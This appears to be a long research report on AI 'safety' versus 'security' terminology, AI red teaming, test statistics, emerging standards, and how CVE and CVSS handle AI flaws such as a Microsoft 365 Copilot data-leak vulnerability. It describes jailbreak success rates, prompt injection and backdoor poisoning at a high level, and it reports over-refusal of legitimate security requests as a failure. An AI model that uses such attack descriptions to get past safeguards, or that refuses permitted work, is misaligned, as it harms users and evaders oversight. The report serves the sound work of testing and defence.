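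Critics of the word "safety" say it covers too much. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the summit's declaration stretched it to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Critics also say the word divides researchers, because some who study present-day harms do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements linked to work on existential risk. They add that a vague word makes "safetywashing" easier, where a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety.

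The reply is that "safety" has taken on a broader meaning because machines can now cause more kinds of harm. Earlier machines could not hold a conversation, but some people have now become emotionally dependent on companion chatbots, and their mental health has suffered. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a January 2023 workshop whose participants wanted to judge harm by the number of people affected as well as by its severity for each. A social media feed that slightly worsens a teenager's body image may reach millions of people every day, and a threshold based on serious injury to an individual would miss that harm. Fearnley and Habli also see a practical benefit for safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers write to show a system is acceptably safe. When "safety" could mean many things, the writer has to specify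 which harms the argument covers and for whom.

The reply is convincing about the harms, but less convincing about using the word "safety" for all of them. Someone should measure both discrimination in hiring software and the effects of chatbots on lonely people, but the two jobs need different tests and different experts. An assessor who certified a product simply as "safe" would have to do both jobs and cover everything else on the list. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether widening the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall, but they ask researchers and policymakers to state which meaning they are using.

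### Renaming the UK institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a broad remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said "both AI safety and security are in scope" and listed four areas for early testing: capabilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers; effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of human control.

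On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other programmes in the department dealt with bias (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

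The founding document contradicts part of that account, since it named bias and discrimination as things to test for. But the *Fortune* headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, overstated the change. The article (Meyer, 2025) described the old institute's targets as "security risks", such as chemical weapons and losing control of a superintelligence, and both stayed in the remit. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle warned of risks from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said the institute would be critical to addressing them. The renamed institute therefore kept the concern that many researchers regard as the core of AI safety, and dropped some of the harms that Fearnley and Habli count as horizontal creep.

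"Security" in the AI Security Institute's new name refers more to national security and protection from crime than to protecting computers. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, interpreted the accompanying partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and intelligence uses of AI, which it thinks carry serious risks of their own. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, has since left both "safety" and "security" out of its mission statement. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

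### One word in Chinese

The renaming is hard to convey in Chinese because engineers translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan* (安全). Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, gives this example at the start of a proposal to translate the two words differently. Chinese writers would keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao* (安保) for security. *Anbao* already refers to guarding people and premises.

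Zhao worries that a distinction without its own word will drop out of forms, indexes and review checklists, even if every engineer understands it. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and change how the car detects obstacles. This security problem would defeat the safety claim. Reviewers who read only of an "*anquan* problem" might check the list of hazards again and never ask how the company protects its updates. Engineers call this kind of joint analysis "security-informed safety", which translates into Chinese as something like "safety-informed safety".

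Zhao considers established usage the most serious objection. China's Cybersecurity Law, its Data Security Law and many technical standards have *anquan* in their titles. Zhao would keep official names unchanged and have new papers and textbooks give both terms. Some critics find *anbao* too suggestive of security guards. Zhao answers that "firewall" was a building term before it was a computing term.

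The car example is hypothetical, and Zhao offers no case in which the shared word led to an accident or a missed attack. German also uses one everyday word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, but Germany still helped write ITSEC, so engineers can evidently work around the problem. Zhao may still be right that they have to repeat explanations, and this burden will be greater where safety and security teams have to review the same system.

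### How much do the experts care?

A July 2026 agenda for AI security gives a rough idea of how much priority specialists would give to fixing the vocabulary. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, began with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met to add to the list and rate each project's importance. Seven others estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted the existing work on each. The cost-effectiveness of a project was:

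average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

A standard taxonomy came ninth on the published list of cost-effective priorities but was not among the ten most important. Its importance score was 15.20, against 35.20 for the project in tenth place and 46.89 for the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. One rating can change these scores a lot, because a 4 out of 5 counted as 10 points and a 5 counted as 100. If ten people rated the taxonomy, a single 5 would supply ten of its 15.20 points. Several of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations on auditing and red teaming (testing by people who act as adversaries), but they have no such obvious interest in a taxonomy. The experts probably considered clearer terms useful and fairly inexpensive, but less pressing than protecting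 the models.

Gekker and colleagues give four examples of unclear terms:

- "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack or the effects of AI on national security.
- "Alignment" can mean that a model serves a particular user or that it respects the values of society.
- "Trustworthiness" can cover robustness, transparency or any number of ethical concerns.
- "Control" can mean the general problem of steering AI or a specific set of safeguards for artificial general intelligence.

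Their own definition of AI security is broad enough to include using security techniques to contain AI agents that may be malicious. Lin and colleagues, however, treat a model that pursues the wrong goals as a safety problem.

The agenda proposes a public glossary that records competing meanings, surveys of how people use the terms, and tests of whether new definitions help readers understand. It also warns against standardising too early, because some disputes about words are really disputes about ideas.

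### The glossaries that exist

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, is the international standard for AI concepts and terminology. It defines basic terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning", and later ISO standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, rely on its vocabulary. It also defines "control", and it defines "trustworthiness" as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed both terms as unclear. China also has a national standard for AI terms, but Zhao found no usable equivalent for "AI assurance" in it.

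NIST's glossary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It classifies attacks on AI by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It aims to give writers of later standards a common language. NIST (2025) also intended it for developers, evaluators and policymakers, and planned to update it every year with help from the American and British institutes. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), was added in May 2026 and still describes the March 2025 edition. Because the glossary covers attacks, it can help people describe the hidden instruction on the web page, but not the innocent page that causes the same leak.

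The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined "AI incident" and "AI hazard" in 2024 so that governments could compare what goes wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, including injury, property damage and violations of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute, two of its researchers helped draft the definitions, drawing on their work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events. People who run a database like this need a definition to decide what to include. The forms for reporting AI flaws still ask for incompatible information.

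### How security's terms settled

Glossaries did not settle security's vocabulary either. The centre that published the Orange Book issued a glossary in 1988, while it was disputing with vendors what its criteria meant. The two standards that Frangopoulos and Eloff compared gave even the word "system" different meanings.

Shared tools seem to have done more to standardize vocabulary. Before CVE, each maker of scanning software had its own names for vulnerabilities. CVE's common numbers let customers match those names without anyone having to agree on a definition of "vulnerability". ATT&CK did something similar for methods of attack. Security products label their alerts with its technique numbers, and analysts have to learn the names to do their jobs. These tools gave people a daily reason to use the same words, but they spread alongside the profession, so it is hard to prove that they caused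 the agreement.

Several groups have copied the approach for AI. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. Chang and colleagues borrowed the layers of objectives, techniques and procedures from security for Cisco's framework, which assigns numbers to 40 techniques and 112 variants. They rate ATLAS and the NIST glossary as incomplete and only Cisco's framework as covering everything, a result to be expected because the comparison is Cisco's own. If each vendor publishes its own numbers, customers will again lack shared identifiers, as they did before CVE.

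The meaning of "prompt injection" is largely settled. Lin and colleagues and Chang and colleagues disagree about what safety is, but they use this term for the same thing, because anyone can demonstrate it on a screen. A catalogue number is unlikely to settle the meaning of "alignment". People who disagree about whether a model should serve its user or society can recognise the same behaviour and still disagree about whether it is a fault.

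## Red teaming: a security test adopted by AI developers

Security specialists and AI developers agree on the meaning of "prompt injection" but not of "red teaming". Both use the latter term for testing by people who act as adversaries. A security red team attacks an organisation to find out whether its defenders notice and respond. An AI red team mostly sends requests to a model to find out whether it will produce something its developer has forbidden.

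### A staged attack on an organisation

The term comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, while its evaluation centre was rating products under the Orange Book. After the attacks of September 2001, security exercises increasingly included entering buildings and deceiving staff.

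A hospital might hire a red team to find out whether an intruder could reach its patient records. The two sides first agree on the scope: the target, the dates, and the systems the team must leave alone, such as life support. A few managers know about the exercise, but the staff who watch the network usually don't. The team then tries to reach the records by any route the agreement allows. Afterwards both sides compare logs to see when the team got in, when someone noticed, and how the staff responded. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the purpose as a realistic test of whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack.

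A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. The testers take one system, such as the hospital's patient website, and report as many exploitable weaknesses as they can find in the time allowed. The people who run the website usually know about the test, and nobody measures how they react. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST treats the red-team exercise as an extension of the penetration test and asks for "comprehensive assessments that reflect real-world conditions" (quoted in Majumdar et al.).

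The outcome of a red-team exercise depends heavily on the organisation under attack. In August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, drew lessons from two exercises that ended very differently (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

### Searching for forbidden outputs

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or security. Less than a year later, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. They quote a definition of red teaming for language models in which participants interact with a model to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour, with no mention of defenders.

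A recent example comes from Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts on cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%.

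Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They score the request and the answer separately, because the seriousness of a finding depends on both. They advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, which the Orange Book's evaluators and vendors had not done for "named objects".

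| | Security red team | AI red team, in the common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach an agreed target and see whether defenders detect and respond | Find inputs that produce forbidden outputs |
| Unit tested | An organisation, including its staff and procedures | A model, or a product built on one |
| Stopping rule | The team reaches the target, the defenders shut it out, or time runs out | The prompts, the time or the money run out |
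| Meaning of a clean result | The defenders stopped this team on this occasion | These testers found no failure with these inputs |
| Repeatability | Low, because staff and defences change | High for a fixed list of prompts, low for people who improvise |

A security exercise can produce a good result even when the attackers get in. If the hospital's staff spot the intruders within an hour, the managers learn that their monitoring works. Most AI tests have no defenders to observe, so the only good result is that the testers found nothing, and they may not have looked hard enough. Raw counts of failures also depend on how hard the testers look. The Technology Coalition, an industry body, warns in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that a higher number of harmful outputs may only show that a company has expanded its testing.

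AI testing has the advantage of being repeatable, since a developer can run the same prompts on every new version of a model. The advantage fades if the prompts leak into the training data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a model trained on a test's contents may score higher than it would on unseen questions, and that keeping the questions private reduces this risk. The network brings together government institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union.

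The choice of testers matters too. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most testing is in English and that most employees doing it have little background in law, history or other cultures. In July, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance of universities and regional experts, an attempt to widen the pool of testers.

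### A thousand trials without a failure

If a pharmacy asks its chatbot 1,000 questions about doses and it never recommends more than the maximum on the packet, the chatbot could still have a flaw that the test missed. Statisticians can, however, estimate an upper limit on how often it fails.

Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot fails on any one question. The probability that it passes *n* questions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

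(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. If customers ask the chatbot a million such questions a day, the result is compatible with up to 3,000 excessive doses a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. The pharmacy would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one a day.

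Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the questions resemble what customers ask. A thousand rewordings of one question about paracetamol would reveal little about how the system answers questions about ibuprofen. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If an automatic grader misses half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample.

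The assumption about the questions doesn't hold for an attacker. Suppose only one question in a million makes the chatbot ignore the dose limit. A random test of 1,000 questions would miss it 99.9% of the time, and ordinary customers would come across it about once a day. An attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt instead of picking questions at random. Once the attacker finds a question that works, it may work every time, and other people can copy it. The chatbot's failure rate against attackers could then approach 100% without any change to the model.

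Human red teamers can adapt in the same way, which makes their tests more realistic. But when they do, their trials are no longer independent, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply. A developer therefore needs separate tests to get a statistical bound for ordinary use and to simulate a realistic attack.

Khlaaf goes further and rejects measures of random failure for software altogether. A hardware part may fail at random, for example because of radiation, and engineers can measure how often that happens. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that can only be removed by changing the design or something similar. Khlaaf thinks counting failures doesn't help uncover such causes. That is a good reason to do more than count failures, but the pharmacy would still want to know how often the chatbot fails on ordinary questions before launching it. That rate depends on the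 questions as well as on the model.

### Rename it or broaden it

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, objects to AI developers' use of the term "red teaming". Security work protects a system from a hostile environment, while safety work prevents the system from causing harm. Testers who probe a model for harmful outputs, so that its developer can retrain it later, are doing safety work, and they don't measure how well the model would resist an attack. Khlaaf suggests calling this boundary or stress testing, which engineers use to find unknown ways a system can fail on unusual inputs. The term "red teaming" implies rigour that the AI version lacks, so it may give people false assurance.

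Khlaaf names no customer whom the term misled. The suggested replacement is also awkward, because a boundary test works best where there is a clear boundary. If a form accepts ages from 0 to 120, a tester tries −1 and 121, but sentences have no such limits. Still, the worry about confusion is reasonable. Singapore proposed an international standard for assessing the quality, including the safety, of systems that answer text prompts with text, but SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* explained red teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks.

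Khlaaf's more practical proposal is to define where a system is supposed to work before testing it. Makers of self-driving cars do this with an "operational design domain", such as motorways in clear weather. Evidence that a car is safe there does not show that it is safe on a city street in the rain. Aviation authorities also certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so its testers can't tell how much is left to test. Khlaaf would assess each intended use separately. If the pharmacy restricted its chatbot to adults asking about the medicines on its shelves, it could draw up a fairly representative set of test questions, and the 3/*n* bound would be more informative.

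Majumdar and colleagues want to keep the term but broaden the practice. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenged a plan before anyone carried it out. In their view, the security field narrowed the idea by treating it as strictly adversarial, and AI companies now miss the point by testing models they have already built. They propose "micro-level" red teaming of the model and "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

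The pharmacy's team would first ask whether a chatbot should discuss doses at all. At the design stage, they might ask how it tells customers that it is unsure. During maintenance, they would check whether its answers had changed, and at retirement they would decide what to do with the stored conversations. The team would include lawyers, ethicists and pharmacists as well as engineers.

Majumdar and colleagues add six recommendations:

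- Study how the parts of a system interact, as well as each part alone.
- Combine red teaming with ordinary testing.
- Set up coordinated disclosure for the flaws that testers find.
- Use findings about the model to reassess the system, and the reverse.
- Plan for threats that arise only when several components or AI agents interact.
- Keep watching for changes in behaviour after release.

This programme would catch problems that no list of prompts can reveal, such as a product that should not have been built. But it covers so much of ordinary risk management that an auditor would struggle to decide whether a company had done it. Majumdar and colleagues propose the programme but report no results from trying it. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate, that the tools still need to be developed, and that security methods may not transfer to probabilistic systems.

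### Microsoft's "indicator light"

Tori Westerhoff, a principal director on Microsoft's AI Red Team, gave a more modest account of the practice in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Westerhoff didn't mention either paper, but the account addresses some of their criticism. The team tries to manipulate AI products before Microsoft releases them and passes examples of weaknesses to the people who build the products. Westerhoff compared this work to an "indicator light". In the comparison, systematic measurement provides the "full workup", and the product and platform teams are the mechanics who make the repairs.

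On this account, red teaming was never meant to provide assurance by itself. Microsoft's team had also tested more than a hundred products, not only the models inside them. The team adapts each test to what the product can do, what data it can reach and how much people trust it, and looks for the failure that would hurt people most. This makes the tests more relevant but harder to compare. Westerhoff would rather update the NIST and MITRE frameworks than create a separate AI security industry, and adds that many of the weaknesses are traditional security vulnerabilities. If so, Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security is harder to apply to a product that can act on a user's files than to a chatbot that only writes text.

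Microsoft was interviewing its own employee, and it sells an automated tool based on the team's methods. Still, the comparison with an indicator light sensibly describes what a red team can do. A customer who reads that a company has red-teamed its product, however, won't necessarily know that the company regards this as a warning light, or that finding no problems is little proof that there are none.

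In the same episode, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that measures of what works in security are "very, very hard to come by", which is a reason not to exaggerate the field's rigour. Security chiefs find it hard to answer when company boards ask how much harm a new defence will prevent. Martin thinks that standards, assurance and testing can take an organisation "80, 90% of the way", a rough estimate from experience, after which it has to use judgment. He also sees an opportunity to set standards for newer technologies such as AI near the start, which people failed to do for the internet.

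### Standards for testing in late 2026

Several organisations are trying to standardise AI red teaming, but the main international standard is unfinished. ISO and IEC are writing it as Part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Work began on 15 April 2025. In late August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage, under the title *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. The project's scope, reproduced by Serbia's national standards body, includes definitions of red teaming for AI and methods for planning and carrying out the tests.

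Parts 2 and 3 of the series are further along. ISO (2025) published Part 2 that November; it applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Part 3, on verification and validation, reached a final draft in 2026, according to ISO (2026). Singapore's proposal is Part 8, which will cover red teaming among other methods and build on Part 7. A working group has prepared a draft, but ISO listed Part 8 at the same early stage as Part 7. If the committee changes its definition of red teaming in Part 7, the people writing Part 8 will have to adopt the change.

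NIST has concentrated on related kinds of testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it requested comments on a draft about automated benchmarks and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduced a companion report intended to make the statistics behind such benchmarks more reliable. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), NIST proposed a four-stage method for designing tests and asked the public how to define "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification".

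Two more drafts followed in November. One is a new edition of Vassilev and colleagues' glossary of attacks. It focuses on AI agents and is open for comments until 18 December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the other, which is open for comments until 22 February. "Uplift" is the extra help a system gives someone compared with, for example, an internet search. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI". Its testing centre, CAISI, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

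NIST has also started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version contains few datasets and tasks. The White House finalised a separate voluntary testing framework on 3 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported the next day that the White House had not disclosed the framework or its metrics. Outsiders therefore could not judge how good the tests were.

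The international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers automated evaluations and explicitly excludes red teaming, even the kinds that testers can automate. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a working group on AI risk and reliability and a benchmark, AILuminate, that scores chatbots' answers to hazardous prompts, but it does not list a red-teaming standard among its benchmarks.

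The most complete guidance so far is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October by OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. The manual divides the work into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation. It covers safety as well as security and calls for findings that others can reproduce. It also connects the testing to an organisation's defensive operations, which makes it closer to the security exercise than a list of prompts is. It is a practical guide rather than a formal ISO or IEC standard, and a customer who wants a red-team test still has to specify in the contract what the testers will attack, what counts as a failure and who will judge it.

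## CVE numbers and severity scores for AI flaws

A red team that finds a fault in ordinary software can report it through a system security specialists have used since 1999. The fault gets a CVE number, a type and a severity score, and customers' tools use all three to work out what needs fixing. The system works fairly well for faults in the software around an AI model, but poorly for the model's own behaviour. CVE is also a less reliable system to copy than it was two years ago, because it has had to take in more than twice as many new vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025.

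### From a report to a patch

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the internet can read patients' files through a clinic's booking software. The researcher reports this to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE programme authorises to assign CVE numbers. There were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many of them are software companies that number the faults in their own products.

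The CNA first decides whether the fault is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define one mainly as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the maker of the booking software is a CNA, it gets the first chance to decide. If the fault is already public and the maker refuses to assign a number or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides instead, so the maker can't easily keep the fault off the list by ignoring it.

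Two faults get separate CVE numbers if the maker could fix one without fixing the other. For each number, the CNA publishes a record that names at least one affected product and the type or cause of the weakness. The record should also list the versions that contain the fix. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of common kinds of programming mistakes, such as letting outside text become an operating-system command (CWE-78).

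Most records also carry a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Building Trust* how security scanners match what they find on a customer's computers against databases of CVE records, then use the scores to rank the results. The clinic's administrator sees the booking software near the top of the list, installs the fixed version and scans again to check that the warning has gone.

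### Scoring a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can work with an organisation's emails and documents. In 2025 it had a flaw that let an attacker without an account obtain information over a network. Microsoft, a CNA, reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 for it on 9 April and published the record on 11 June. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, reproduces the record with the scores from Microsoft and NIST.

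Microsoft published its score as a vector, a string of abbreviations that anyone can check. It begins with AV:N, which means the attacker can work over the network. Each part is a judgment about the flaw. FIRST, the international forum of security teams that maintains CVSS, gives most of these judgments a numerical weight in its *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*.

| Question | Microsoft's answer | Weight |
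|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? (AV) | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? (AC) | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do anything? (UI) | No | 0.85 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? (S) | Yes, "scope changed" | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
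| Loss of integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability (A) | None | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* turn these into a score in three steps. The first four weights measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The last three measure the damage. The formula combines them so that several kinds of loss count for more than one, but never add up to more than 1:

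Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because the scope changed, the impact is:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.717

The base score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the result is 9.3, which counts as critical.

NIST's analysts scored the same flaw at 7.5, which is high rather than critical. They agreed with Microsoft about the attack and about confidentiality, but judged that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component and that integrity was unaffected. With the simpler formula for unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595, and adding 3.887 gives 7.48. Both calculations are correct, but a customer who patches critical flaws at once and leaves the others until the end of the month would patch this one immediately under Microsoft's score and wait under NIST's.

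Customers had no patch to install for this flaw, though, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Their scanners had nothing to look for either. The CVE record is tagged "exclusively hosted service" and has a dash where the version number would normally be. The CVE number was still useful as a common name for the flaw.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under CWE-77, command injection, while Microsoft's current record uses CWE-74, a broader category of injection.

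### A chatbot that recommends an overdose

The Copilot flaw involved an attacker and a loss of confidentiality, but the pharmacy chatbot can recommend too much medicine without either. Suppose it gives a dangerous dose in one of every 200 conversations about a child's fever, and a parent notices and reports the error.

A CNA would probably refuse to assign a number, because nobody has gained access to anything and the rules advise against treating behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. There is some room for argument, since the definition also covers behaviour that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". But a limit on doses is a safety policy, and would count as a security policy only on a generous reading. If the supplier calls the fault a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree, and a CNA that can't clearly decide should lean towards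 assigning a number.

If a CNA did accept the report, it would have to decide how many flaws there were. The chatbot might make the same mistake about both paracetamol and ibuprofen, or make it only in Spanish. The usual test is whether the supplier could fix one fault without fixing the other. With ordinary code, an engineer can usually tell by looking at the lines responsible. Retraining a model might correct its answers about paracetamol but not ibuprofen, correct both, or make one worse, and the developer may not know which until afterwards.

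A CVE record can use dates instead of version numbers, which makes versions less of a problem. Amazon's November 2026 record for Kiro Web, a hosted programming tool, lists the service as affected from 18 May to 30 October 2026. Dates work here because Amazon fixed the flaw. The pharmacy's supplier, however, might retrain its model and only reduce dangerous answers from one in 200 conversations to one in 20,000. A CVE record can list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, but it has no status for a flaw that has become rarer.

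The supplier may also fail to reproduce the fault. If it asks the chatbot about a child's fever 100 times, it has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing no dangerous answer. An honest supplier could test the report, see nothing wrong and close it.

The severity score fails completely. If the chatbot reveals no secrets, alters no data and stays online, the three losses are all zero:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0

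NIST's equations set the score to 0 whenever the impact is 0, even if the fault occurs easily and harms many children. CVSS 4.0, a newer version of the scale, has an optional safety field, but filling it in doesn't change the base score. Amazon left this field undefined for Kiro Web.

Even if the flaw had a CVE number and a severity score, the pharmacy could do little with them. A scanner checks which products and versions are present, but it doesn't test a model's answers across 200 conversations about fever. The pharmacy could add a program that checks every dose against the packet. That might work very well for its own product, but the model would go on making the same mistake for the supplier's other customers.

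### Most issues are in the applications

The CVE programme does not exclude AI. Its rules forbid CNAs to base a decision solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. But the rules also say that bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not usually count as a vulnerability. This seems to cover many jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, since nobody claims that the filters against them are perfect.

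The programme's governing board has been trying to give more specific guidance. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2024), a blog post on AI-related vulnerabilities was meant to begin a series. By October 2025, an AI working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI (CVE Board, 2025). The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The board asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not yet decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

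In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should go to flaws in the software around a model. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database and an attacker uses this to extract data, the fault is in the website, because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA thinks the same applies to a model that follows a malicious prompt. Before numbering a flaw in a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether a number would help users fix that particular model. Its answer is nearly always no, because almost any model is open to the same families of attack. The one possible exception is a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden behaviour, because there is then a specific set of bad files to identify and withdraw.

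NVIDIA sells AI hardware and software and publishes its own models, so it benefits if CVE numbers go to other people's applications. The argument is still fairly good for prompt injection. A manipulated model does much less damage if it can only chat than if it can run commands, and the application's maker decides whether it can run them. But the Kiro record weakens the claim that a CVE number can't provide useful information about particular models. Amazon wrote that the flaw arose in combination with specific models and named five, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The fault was in Amazon's product, but the choice of model affected whether an attacker could exploit it.

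The published records are mostly consistent with the programme's view. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, and judged 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these concerned traditional vulnerabilities in the software supply chain for AI. Only about 670, or 0.52% of all records, involved attacks specific to AI.

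Prompt injection now has its own type, CWE-1427, though people use it inconsistently. CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing users' text from the developer's instructions. In early December 2026, 32 records cited it. Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw the broader type instead. The 32 records include a fault in IBM's operating system for business servers, but its description involves only an unsafe call to a software library and no language model, so the label looks like a mistake. According to the entry, some jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections may also belong under a different type. Counting records would therefore give a poor estimate of how common prompt injection is.

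OpenAI, which is a CNA for its own products, has a stricter policy. In its assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to separate channels for safety issues. It will also generally not reserve CVE numbers for faults on its servers. If Microsoft had followed the same policy, the Copilot flaw might never have had a number. Customers may want a public record so they can find out that their data was exposed for a few months, though OpenAI can reasonably argue that they don't need a warning about something they can't fix.

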